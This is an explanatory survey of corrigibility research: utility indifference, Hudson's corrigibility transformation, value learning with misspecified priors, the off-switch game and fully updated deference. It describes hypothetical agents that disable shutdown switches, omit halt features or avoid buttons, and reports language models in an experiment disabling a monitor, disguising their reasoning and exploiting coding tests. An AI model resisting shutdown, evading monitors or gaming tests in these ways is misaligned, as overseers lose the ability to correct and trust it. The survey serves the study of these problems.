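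The robot also gives no weight to the values it is about to acquire. Suppose burning its store of flower seed in the morning would raise the grass score by 0.1 and reduce its expected flower score from 25 to 0. The robot would burn the seed, because the switch would then be worth 0 − 0 + 10.1. Armstrong calls this willingness to sacrifice future values a feature of the design, because indifference requires it, but grants that it may be undesirable.

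Everitt and colleagues get a similar effect without the correction terms. They use the type of agent described in the first section, which judges the future by its current function and ignores how a rewrite of that function would change its later choices. In the rocks and diamonds example, this agent neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, so the user corrects it as it passes and it gathers diamonds.

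Everitt and colleagues propose combining the families in an uninfluenceable learner that plans as though its learning process will never change. The agent can prepare for several corrections its user might make, and it has no reason to stop the user from replacing the process if the learning goes wrong.

### Nothing to protect the switch

An agent that doesn't care whether it receives a signal has no reason to keep the receiver working. Armstrong accepted this for a shutdown button, noting that the agent might dismantle the apparatus if it needed the materials, and that designers would have to add other safeguards. The Arbital article *Utility indifference* sets a higher standard. The agent should neither cause nor prevent the use of the switch, but it should want the switch to keep working, even if the agent can modify itself.

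Soares and colleagues prove that a version of indifference fails to meet this standard. Their agent has one utility function for normal operation and another for shutdown, and a correction like Armstrong's makes its expected utility the same whether or not somebody presses the shutdown button. They imagine the agent starting a construction project and writing the software that will run the heavy machinery. The agent could write the software so that the machines halt when somebody presses the button.

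Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding the halt feature lowers the agent's normal score from 10 to 9.99, and that leaving it out gives a score of −1,000 under the shutdown function if somebody presses the button. With the feature, the agent expects 9.99 whether or not anyone presses the button. Without it, the correction for a press cancels the −1,000 and adds the normal score, so the agent expects −1,000 + 1,000 + 10 = 10 and leaves the feature out. The same reasoning applies when the agent rewrites its own code or builds a successor, however small the gain in the normal score and however large the loss under the shutdown function.

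They also found that the agent may have a reason to press its own button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10, and the correction makes the pressed case worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

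How far these objections apply to Armstrong's own design is less clear. Soares and colleagues write that his version avoids the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour, but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles. Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, nevertheless lists two problems for indifference that a small change might solve, which are that the agent neglects its updating machinery and that it builds subagents without it. Soares and colleagues think a different treatment of hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but that the machinery problem is harder because compensating the agent for losses is central to indifference.

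### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts by giving the agent a free way to refuse any update. This sounds reckless, but it means that the agent has nothing to gain from paying to prevent one. The agent then receives a reward for each action equal to the long-run reward that it predicts under its original goal *if it refused all updates*, whether or not it does refuse. A small bonus, δ, goes to actions that accept them:

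reward = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts.

Q is the predicted long-run reward for taking action a in state s. The agent gets this reward when it chooses the action and cares about nothing that happens afterward, so it has no incentive to preserve its goal.

In Hudson's main example, an agent heading for a target must cross a tile that may send it a shutdown signal. It can first detour to a button that disables the signal. Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1 and the signal arrives half the time.

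| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal, with δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly and accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button and accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The transformed agent goes directly to the target and accepts shutdown if the signal comes. It doesn't try to trigger the signal, because it earns the bonus for being willing to shut down rather than for being shut down. The coin trick fails for a similar reason. The agent scores the arm as if it would refuse to shut down, so pressing the button after tails adds nothing to the 5 it expects from the toss.

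Hudson proves that the transformation does not reduce performance before the first update request, and extends it to agents that the original agent creates. The extended version allows updates to be refused on behalf of those agents without penalty, and penalizes creating any that would resist correction. This deals with the construction project, but it assumes that the designers already know which actions create such agents. Hudson suggests that, for now, they could approximate the list of these actions by including any that train a neural network on a goal that resists correction.

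The main result has other conditions. The original goal must not include its own preservation as an end in itself. The performance guarantee requires that an action have the same consequences whatever goal motivates it, which may not hold if people treat agents differently according to their goals. The designers must specify the channels through which legitimate updates arrive. Blocking a channel must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, because otherwise it has no reason to avoid doing so.

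Hudson trained agents on a grid with two shutdown tiles, only one of which was a designated channel. Each tile sent a signal 90% of the time. Across 64 training runs, transformed agents accepted a designated shutdown in 89% of tests when both tiles were active and in 92% when only the designated tile was, about as often as they received a signal. Agents trained in other ways accepted a designated shutdown less than 10% of the time. Removing the option to refuse did not help, because most agents trained without it learned to disable the designated tile.

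A second experiment showed the danger of simply rewarding updates. The agents picked fruit, and certain fruit triggered an update. Agents with a large reward for updating accepted updates readily but often ignored ripe fruit beside them to go after fruit that triggered an update.

Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected that intention in their reasoning. When the models had the original goal of passing and knew that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to exploit the tests in 92% of cases, compared with 87% with the original goal. The transformation made the models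 accept oversight but did not improve their goal, which it was not designed to do.

### A new goal or a better estimate

The families differ most clearly when an agent can see a change coming. Suppose the gardening robot knows at nine in the morning that its owner will ask for wild flowers at noon. A value learner that passes the expectation test already assigns a high probability to the owner wanting flowers, so it leaves them standing. A robot with Armstrong's correction terms mows them down until noon and then starts planting. The value learner treats the request as evidence about what was right all along, so any flowers it cut earlier were a mistake, whereas for the indifferent robot the request changes what it should do only from noon onwards.

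The indifferent robot maximises a single function all day, made up of u, v and the correction terms, and its designers could write this function down in advance. But the correction terms are there to cancel any preference between the two goals, and nothing in the function represents uncertainty about which goal the owner really holds, so the signal can't be evidence about that. The robot's utility function for its work has changed, and because no prior or linking rule justifies the change, it is value drift rather than value update.

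Replacing the agent's goal in this way is drift that the designers want, and authorisation makes it legitimate. Armstrong wants the agent to be indifferent only to changes that its program prescribes, and to resist illegitimate ones. Hudson's designated channels have the same purpose. An engineer would check a value update against the agent's prior, its linking rule and the evidence, but checking a replacement would require knowing who sent the signal and whether the sender was entitled to send it. An authorised goal can still be a bad one, and Hudson warns that people with access to the channel could redirect a system from broadly beneficial goals to their private interests.

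## When the right values are missing from the prior

A value learner that updates correctly can still settle on the wrong goal, because conditioning only redistributes probability among the candidate goals its designers listed. Because Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities, a candidate that starts at zero stays at zero, however well it would have explained the evidence.

Suppose the gardening robot again starts by assigning a probability of 50% to a lawn, 30% to a meadow and 20% to a vegetable bed, but its owner wants a wildlife pond, which the designers never thought of. Each evening the owner praises the grass, the wild flowers or the vegetables. Under the robot's linking rule, an owner who wants one of the three gardens praises the matching feature with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The owner actually praises the flowers 50% of the time, the vegetables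 30% and the grass 20%. If the remarks arrive in exactly those proportions, the robot's probabilities change as follows.

| Candidate | At the start | After 10 remarks | After 20 remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 50% | 0.3% | Under 0.001% |
| Meadow | 30% | 98.7% | 99.98% |
| Vegetable bed | 20% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Pond | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every remark about flowers multiplies the odds of a meadow against a lawn by eight, and every remark about grass divides them by eight. Flowers come up more often, so the robot becomes almost certain of the meadow. The meadow is the least bad of the three explanations for the remarks, but another option might suit the owner better. If the vegetable plan included a water trough that frogs could use, the owner might much prefer it, but the robot would still plant the meadow.

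The robot has not drifted. It still has the prior, candidates and linking rule it started with, it passes the expectation test, and it cannot steer what it learns. Its designers have still failed. A statistician could spot the problem, because an owner who wanted a meadow would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of praising flowers ten times or fewer in twenty evenings. But conditioning only compares the candidates with one another, so the robot cannot detect that they all fit badly.

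Telling the robot about the pond may not help either. If its linking rule gives the remark "I'd like a pond" the same small probability under every candidate, the remark won't change the robot's beliefs about them. If that probability is zero under every candidate, the robot can't update at all, because Bayes' rule would have it divide zero by zero. An engineer could add a candidate that values a pond, but that is value drift by definition, and the robot has a reason to resist it because a pond is a waste of ground under all its current candidates.

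Research on assistance games mostly sets this problem aside. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the usual assumption that both players know the initial distribution from which the human's goal comes.

### Why behaviour does not reveal the linking rule

A longer list of candidates would help only if the linking rule were also right, and engineers cannot learn that rule just by watching people. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine an observer who can already predict everything a person will do. To work out what the person wants, the observer has to split this behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. Any reward function can be made to fit any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and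 produce the behaviour anyway.

Suppose the robot's owner waters the flowers every evening. All of these explanations fit:

- The owner values watering the flowers and always does what they value most.
- The owner hates watering the flowers and always does what they value least.
- The owner has no preferences at all and waters the flowers by rote.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work for inferring a planner and a reward function, where they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

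1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit can compute the behaviour by applying one to the other. So no explanation that fits can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself.
2. Each of the three explanations above needs only a description of the behaviour and a few more lines of code. The reward function for the happy waterer, for instance, gives 1 to whatever the owner in fact does and 0 to everything else.
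3. All three are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.

The same reasoning applies to an explanation with realistic values and biases. If the sign of every reward is reversed, and the planner reverses it again before acting, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer, but the person now supposedly wants the opposite of everything they want. Both explanations predict the same actions, so observing the person can't change their relative probability. If a value learner started by giving each a probability of one half, its expected utility for every outcome would be zero, and it would have no reason to choose one action over another.

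Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a loophole in their argument. Program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Their proof assumes a language that can express operations such as reversing a sign briefly, which seems fair. They also conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer than the three silly ones, and support this with examples such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number like the last digits of someone's social security number affects what they will pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to specify how large this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The more worrying result, about opposite values, doesn't depend on this conjecture.

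People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation alone. These are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Designers of a value learner have to put such assumptions into the linking rule. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses learning the relation between rewards and behaviour from examples in which the rewards are already known. This approach could capture biases that nobody has written down, but someone has to decide what the people in the examples wanted, so the labels also depend on normative assumptions.

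Economists face the same difficulty. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) describes data on how a population chooses between two goods. If everyone is rational, half the people must be willing to give up a lot of one good for the other, and half only a little. But the data also fit a population in which everyone is willing to make the same moderate trade-off and half choose irrationally. A policy meant to give people what they want would be quite different in the two cases.

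An approximately right linking rule may be good enough for some purposes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the model leads to faulty conclusions about rewards. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) holds that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error. Some people's rewards are also hard to infer even with the right model. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), the behaviour of someone who doesn't discount the future at a constant rate doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to determine what would be best for them. People who are still learning what to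 do pose a similar problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that an observer who assumes only that such a person's regret becomes negligible over time can generally recover the person's favourite action in each situation, but not how they rank the rest. Stronger assumptions about how the person learns allow better estimates.

### A sign error in the assistance game

The guarantees for assistance games depend on the robot having the right model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how these guarantees fail when a programmer makes one mistake. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the original name for the assistance game.

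In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows θ. The human recommends an action, and the robot decides whether to follow the advice. The robot has the correct formula in 90% of games. In the other 10%, a sign error makes it score the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which beats the safe action for either value of θ. It then ignores the human, and no evidence about θ could change its choice. The faulty formula coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games, and each of these loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% of games can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the human does better not to play.

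Carey then gives the human a shutdown button that they can use before the damage is done, and tries several designs.

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Best average for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the button | Ignores it | Negative |
| The code forces the robot to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The code forces it to obey, but it can avoid the place where the button works | Avoids that place | Negative |
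| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a sound robot | 0 |
| As above, with compensation for shutting down, and avoidance costs a little | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| As above, with compensation, and avoidance pays a little | Avoids the place | Negative |

Compensation here means a simple form of Armstrong's utility indifference, and whether it works depends on small details. For example, if the robot could use the button's parts, it would benefit from avoidance.

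Earlier theorems, including those for the off-switch game, don't apply to these cases because they assume that the robot's probabilities for θ are correct given its evidence. A robot with the wrong formula misreads the human's advice, so its probabilities may not approach the truth as it gets more evidence. Carey notes that a mistaken prior would produce the same failures.

One proposal has the robot check its own model by following orders for a set number of steps, then acting independently only if the model predicted those orders well. Carey gives a counterexample in which the robot can't distinguish between two actions, one good and one bad. The human always chooses the good action, but the robot records both as the same action, so it predicts the orders perfectly and passes the check. From then on it performs the bad action, and if the good action was shutting down, it never shuts down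 again.

Carey chose the 10% error rate and the loss of 50, so the example shows that the guarantees can fail but doesn't estimate how often they would. Later work looks for protection that doesn't depend on learning the right values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five corrigibility conditions set by Soares and colleagues across a class of environments in which the agent can rewrite its own rewards or shut down. It proposes separate safety objectives that take strict priority over the agent's task. This makes the agent's safety less dependent on its estimate of human values, though designers still have to specify the safety objectives correctly.

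### Goals that no longer fit the world

An agent whose prior leaves out the right values may need to change in a way that conditioning can't produce. A new model of the world can force such a change. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its new model may not contain the things its goal refers to, so it can't plan until it has translated the goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is a model of what the world consists of.

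De Blanc's translation method starts with a mapping φ, which gives, for each state s in the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state o in the old one. The new utility of s is then

U_new(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) × U_old(o).

To find φ, a program looks for two mappings between the models, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible in how actions change the state and in what the agent sees.

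In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks its corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. The program's best result after ten runs maps each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one, and maps the new middle position about equally to the two old inner positions. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

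The mapping doesn't translate other goals as well. If the agent had wanted to stand one step from the left-hand end, the same mapping would give that position a utility of 1 and the new middle position about 0.5. Nobody chose the middle position's value, and the agent's old goal doesn't determine it. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

Whether such a translation is drift depends on when the method is chosen. De Blanc suggests that an agent could start with probabilities over many ontologies and have its utility function translated into all of them before it starts running. The change to quantum physics would then be an ordinary value update. If the agent picks a method only when the crisis arrives, the result doesn't follow from its prior or linking rule, so by definition it has drifted. But it can hardly keep its old goal unchanged,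 because that goal no longer determines what it should do.

### Becoming aware of new possibilities

Philosophers study a more general version of the problem under the name "awareness growth". Conditioning works on a fixed set of possibilities, but someone who thinks of a new possibility changes the set, as Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. In their example, you are wondering what film a cinema will show tonight and have considered only thrillers and comedies in French or German. If you realize that the language might be easy or difficult, you split possibilities you already had, which they call refinement. If you realize that the film might be a drama, you add a new possibility, which they call expansion.

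A popular rule for both cases is Reverse Bayesianism, under which the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. If an engineer adds the pond to the gardening robot's original list at 20%, the lawn, meadow and vegetable bed fall to 40%, 24% and 16%, which keeps them in the ratio 5:3:2. The rule doesn't determine how to choose the 20%. In *Decision theory with a human face* (2017), Bradley defends a version of the rule as the most conservative way to change one's mind.

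Steele and Stefánsson argue that Reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. Suppose you see your partner going into your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. This new possibility should make an affair less likely relative to an ordinary warm friendship, even though you had already considered both. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to other counterexamples by separating two stages, in which the agent first revises its set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to cover them. On this view, a rule such as Reverse Bayesianism can apply only after the revision is complete.

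An agent can also prepare for possibilities it has not thought of by giving some probability to "something else". Suppose the gardening robot had started with 1% on this catch-all, scaled down its other probabilities to match, and treated all three kinds of remark as equally likely under the catch-all. The catch-all's probability would have risen to about 47% after the same 20 remarks, and to about 96% after 40 remarks in the same proportions. The robot would have learned that its list was wrong, but not that its owner wanted a pond.

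The catch-all also needs a utility function, and it is unclear what that should be. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson think an agent can make a rough estimate from experience. For instance, a policy maker considering a drastic new climate technology might give its unforeseen effects a negative value because those of past major technologies have tended to be bad.

They also propose a counterpart of the reflection principle for people who expect their awareness to grow. Suppose you give sun and cloud 40% each and leave 20% for weather you have not thought of. You may believe that once you identify it, you will give sun either 60% or 20%, with even odds. The principle allows this because the average is still 40%, even though the ratio of sun to cloud is certain to change, which Reverse Bayesianism forbids. A similar principle for preferences says that you should not prefer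 the beach now if you predict that greater awareness alone would make you prefer to stay at home. Someone who violated this principle would be willing to pay to stop their better-informed self from choosing. Neither principle applies if something else will interfere, such as a mind-altering drug or an experience that transforms the person's basic values.

### Refining a value

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, argue that an agent has a positive reason to work out its values in more detail. They begin with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. Each can agree to divide it or try to take it all. Suppose the whole orange is worth 10 to either of them (an invented number). Dividing it "somehow" seems to be worth 5 to each, and so does an even chance of winning a fight for it. It seems that neither can gain unless the other loses.

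They then think about what they want the orange for. The arborist mainly wants the seeds to grow more trees, and the baker mainly wants the zest from the rind. Suppose the fruit with its seeds is worth 8 to the arborist and 2 to the baker, and the rind is worth 2 to the arborist and 8 to the baker. They now see that "divide it" could mean two different acts. Each gets 8 if the arborist takes the fruit and the baker takes the rind, but only 2 if they do the reverse. The two divisions still average 5 for each of them, but they can now choose the one that gives each of them 8.

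In the general model, an agent takes an available act A and splits it into two versions using a distinction that it had not considered before. It doesn't know what the distinction will be, but it has expectations about the result. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities it will give the two versions after reflection, and p₁ and p₂ the probabilities it will give them. The **refinement reflection principle** requires that

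U₀(A) = E[ (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂) / (p₁ + p₂) ],

where U₀(A) is the agent's present valuation of A. The agent can expect its valuation to change, but not in any particular direction on average. London and Mohseni also assume that the agent is genuinely uncertain about the result, in a sense that makes it practically impossible for the two versions to turn out exactly equal.

The main theorem is that, if both assumptions hold, refining the act that currently looks best has strictly positive expected value. Before refining, the agent can expect only the weighted average of the values of the act's two versions. Afterwards it can choose the better version, whose value exceeds that average because the two values are unequal and each has some weight. It can also still choose any of its other acts. The theorem resembles Good's result about free evidence, but here the agent learns about its values.

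Suppose the gardening robot values a meadow at 6 and a lawn at 5, and could think harder about which seeds to sow. It expects one of two equally likely results, and thinks the two seed mixes are equally likely to produce a meadow.

| Result of reflection | Native mix | Ornamental mix | Average for the meadow | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The native mix is excellent | 9 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Both are ordinary | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
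| Expected | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 7.5 |

The expected average is 6, which matches the robot's present valuation, so the principle holds. Reflection raises the expected value of the robot's choice from 6 to 7.5, so it should be willing to give up as much as 1.5 to reflect. London and Mohseni show that if every refinement requires giving up the same amount of value and each brings a smaller gain than the one before, the agent should keep refining as long as the next gain is at least as large as that amount.

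The result extends to conflicts between values and between agents. Refinement may reveal an act that is best by both of two competing values, so the agent need not decide how to weigh them. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, refinement by one player raises the expected payoff of both at the best equilibrium if the changes to their payoffs are independent. This wouldn't help in chess or poker, whose rules keep the players' interests opposed. In bargaining, both sides expect to gain if they may turn out to care about different parts of what they are dividing.

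These results depend heavily on the refinement reflection principle, which an agent may not satisfy. Suppose the robot's first valuation is too high. It values the meadow at 6, but predicts that reflection would give the two mixes values of either 5 and 3 or 4 and 2, for an average of 3.5. Its best option after reflecting would be worth 5, so it seems to lose 1 by reflecting and has a reason not to. Yet reflecting would keep it from planting a meadow that its more careful judgement would rate at 3.5. Under the principle, the robot should lower its valuation immediately. As with the expectation test, this is good advice only if the later judgement is better.

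An agent can also satisfy the principle without learning anything, just as it can pass the expectation test. Suppose both seed mixes are really worth 6 to the owner, but the robot "reflects" by tossing a coin and assigning about 10 to one mix and about 2 to the other. The average stays at 6, as the principle requires, and a little random variation supplies the uncertainty. By the theorem, reflection is worth about 4, but the owner still gets a garden worth 6. The theorem measures the gain by the agent's refined utilities, so it shows a real improvement only if those utilities are more accurate than the coarse utility they replace. London and Mohseni have in mind agents who work out more precisely what they are already committed to. This reasonably describes the arborist and the baker, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that an agent's reflection works this way.

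The agent must also be able to choose between the versions it has distinguished. If the robot has to sow whatever seed the shop delivers, it gains nothing from knowing that the native mix is better.

### Which revisions to allow

A designer could forbid all revision of the prior. This protects the agent from anyone who wants to corrupt its values, and it is the right policy if the candidate utility functions include the correct one and the linking rule is sound. Otherwise it makes the designer's mistake permanent, as with the robot that is 99.98% sure of the meadow.

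Allowing only refinement is an attractive compromise, because the agent keeps its broad commitments and should not expect its valuation of any of them to rise or fall. Refinement is still value drift under the definition used here, since the agent acquires distinctions that its candidates did not contain, but the agent can endorse it beforehand. How much refinement can repair depends on what the original candidates meant. If "meadow" meant a garden full of wildlife, the robot could divide it into a dry meadow and one with a pond, and so discover what its owner wants. This would not work if "meadow" meant only long grass, because none of the subdivisions would include a pond.

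A catch-all makes this limit much weaker. London and Mohseni treat the discovery of a completely new act as the refinement of a catch-all act, and a designer could treat new candidate values the same way. Almost any new value could then count as a refinement of "something else". The reflection principle would constrain only the average over everything the catch-all might contain, so it would do little to exclude a bad value that happened to come up.

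A more ambitious policy gives the agent a higher-level prior, a set of probabilities over priors. Schipper (2025) describes an agent that acts on whichever prior it considers most probable. When it becomes aware of something new, it updates its priors and its confidence in each, and may then switch to acting on a different one. Schipper suggests this may suit transformative experiences and ideas.

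If the agent averages over its priors instead, the result is equivalent to a single prior. Suppose the gardening robot gives 90% to its original list and 10% to a list on which a pond has a probability of 20%. It then gives the pond a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, which ordinary conditioning can raise if the evidence supports it. This would greatly help an owner who wants a pond, but not one who wants a skating rink, which is on neither list. The designers could add probabilities over sets of lists, and then over sets of those, but at every level they would have to choose a prior that might leave something out.

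The regress ends wherever the designers accept a prior that the agent cannot revise, unless people outside the agent can step in. Carey's preferred way to let them do so is a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the agent even when its prior, reward function and list of actions are all wrong. The agent would need no incentive to remove or ignore the module and at least a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework.

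## What happens to deference once the agent has learned all it can

An agent defers when it lets a human decide, or switch it off, instead of acting on its own estimate. An agent that is uncertain about its utility function has a reason to defer, because human corrections carry information about its goal. That reason weakens as the agent learns. A simple game shows why deference is worthwhile for an uncertain agent and how the benefit can disappear.

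### The off-switch game

In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot is considering a single action. The action would give the human a utility of U. The human knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the off switch, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
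- It can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

A rational human allows the action if U is at least zero and presses the switch otherwise, so waiting always leads to the larger of U and 0. The robot's objective is the human's utility. It therefore compares

E[max(U, 0)] with max(E[U], 0),

where the left side is the value of waiting and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. The left side is never smaller. It is strictly larger whenever the robot thinks the action might help and might also do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to Good's result about free information, since the human's decision reveals whether U is above or below zero.

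Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. Acting at once is worth 1. Waiting is worth Φ(1/σ) + σφ(1/σ), where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. If σ is 2, waiting is worth 1.396, a gain of 0.396. If σ is 0.5, the gain is only 0.004. If waiting reduces the payoff by 0.05, perhaps because it takes time, the very uncertain robot still waits and the more confident one acts, even though both have the same objective and the same average estimate of U.

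Hudson points out that this result applies only to an agent that is already trying to maximise the human's utility, and that building such an agent is a difficult open problem.

### Humans who make mistakes

Waiting helps only because the human's choice depends on U. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and would do better to decide alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study an intermediate case, a human who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how error-prone the human is. With β = 1, the human allows an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 3 about 95% of the time. The table applies this model to the normal beliefs above.

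| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Act at once | Wait for a rational human | Wait for an error-prone human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.396 | 1.210 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.004 | 0.769 |
| 0 (certain) | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |

A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfectly rational human, and loses by waiting for anyone else. Sometimes we would want a robot not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

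A very small error rate in the human's answers can end deference. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers a robot assistant, Rob, that can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so booking without asking has an expected utility of 40. If Alice's answer always matched her preferences, asking her and obeying would be worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, the value falls to 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking.

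Rob still has no reason to avoid information. If ε is 2%, asking and obeying is worth about 39.7, but hearing Alice's answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book regardless of what Alice said. Neth argues that deferring, unlike learning, requires an agent to give up the option of overruling the answer. Some agents can even have good reason to refuse free information, such as those that give extra weight to bad outcomes or aren't certain they will condition correctly. Exact conditioning is computationally intractable in general, so a capable agent would have grounds to doubt that it will condition correctly.

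*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how a robot's obedience changes over a series of orders from an error-prone human. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the human values. In simulations with ten actions to choose from, the robot obeyed less often as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. It also produced more value for the human than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational.

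### The problem of fully updated deference

An agent is fully updated when it expects no further evidence to change its probabilities over the candidate utility functions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that such an agent's loss of obedience defeats the whole approach.

1. For an agent to defer because of its uncertainty, it must believe that human behaviour carries information about the correct utility function.
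2. If it believes this, it can learn about that function by observing people, and can then pursue the function itself.
3. Any uncertainty that it can't resolve averages out, so the agent ends up maximising one fixed utility function.
4. It then has no reason to let people switch it off if it expects to do better by that function than they would.
5. An agent that foresees this has a reason to avoid being switched off now, because shutdown would stop it from learning the function and acting on it.

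Suppose the gardening robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want a lawn, a meadow or a vegetable bed. The right garden is worth 10 if the robot plants it, and a wrong one is worth 0. The owner is a worse gardener but knows what they want. The robot has started on a lawn when the owner reaches for the off switch.

| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Plant one of the three at a guess | 3.3 |
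| Plant some of each | 4 |
| Accept shutdown and leave the garden to the owner | 6 |
| Disable the switch, watch the owner until the answer is clear, then plant | 9 |

If the robot had only the first three options, it would accept shutdown, but the fourth is better even though the delay reduces its value by 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the human's use of the switch is the only source of information about U in their game, and that if there were others, the robot might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide.

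*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, gives a more extreme example. An AI has the badly wrong goal of filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to shut it down, arguing that they know their favourite colour and it doesn't. The AI asks them what the colour is, and once they answer, it has no further reason to keep them around.

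### Do the steps hold?

The first two steps are hard to avoid, because whatever makes pressing a switch informative will usually make people's other behaviour informative too. The agent may never learn everything, since even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour may not reveal their values, as the previous section explained. But the remaining uncertainty doesn't preserve deference, because if no possible observation would help the agent choose between two candidate utility functions, it can only average them. In the exchange, Yudkowsky says that an agent stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain.

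A linking rule that makes human behaviour uninformative about the correct utility function would stop the agent from learning the function by watching people, but it would not preserve deference. A press of the off switch is also human behaviour, so it would be uninformative too, and the agent would be fully updated about human behaviour from the start. If the human allows an action with the same probability p whatever its utility, the expected utility of waiting is p × E[U], which is less than that of acting whenever E[U] is positive and p is below 1.

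Designers might try a weaker version, in which people are good at getting what they want but their behaviour doesn't reveal which candidate utility function is correct. But if people do fairly well under every remaining candidate, a capable agent can probably find a plan that does better under all of them. If the gardening robot found a mixed garden worth 7 under each of its three candidates, it would no longer leave the job to an owner who could achieve only 6.

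Designers could also make the agent think its evidence is noisier than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of their game in which the robot gets an imperfect signal of the human's preferences. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait, but past a certain point it reduced the value of the robot's work. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

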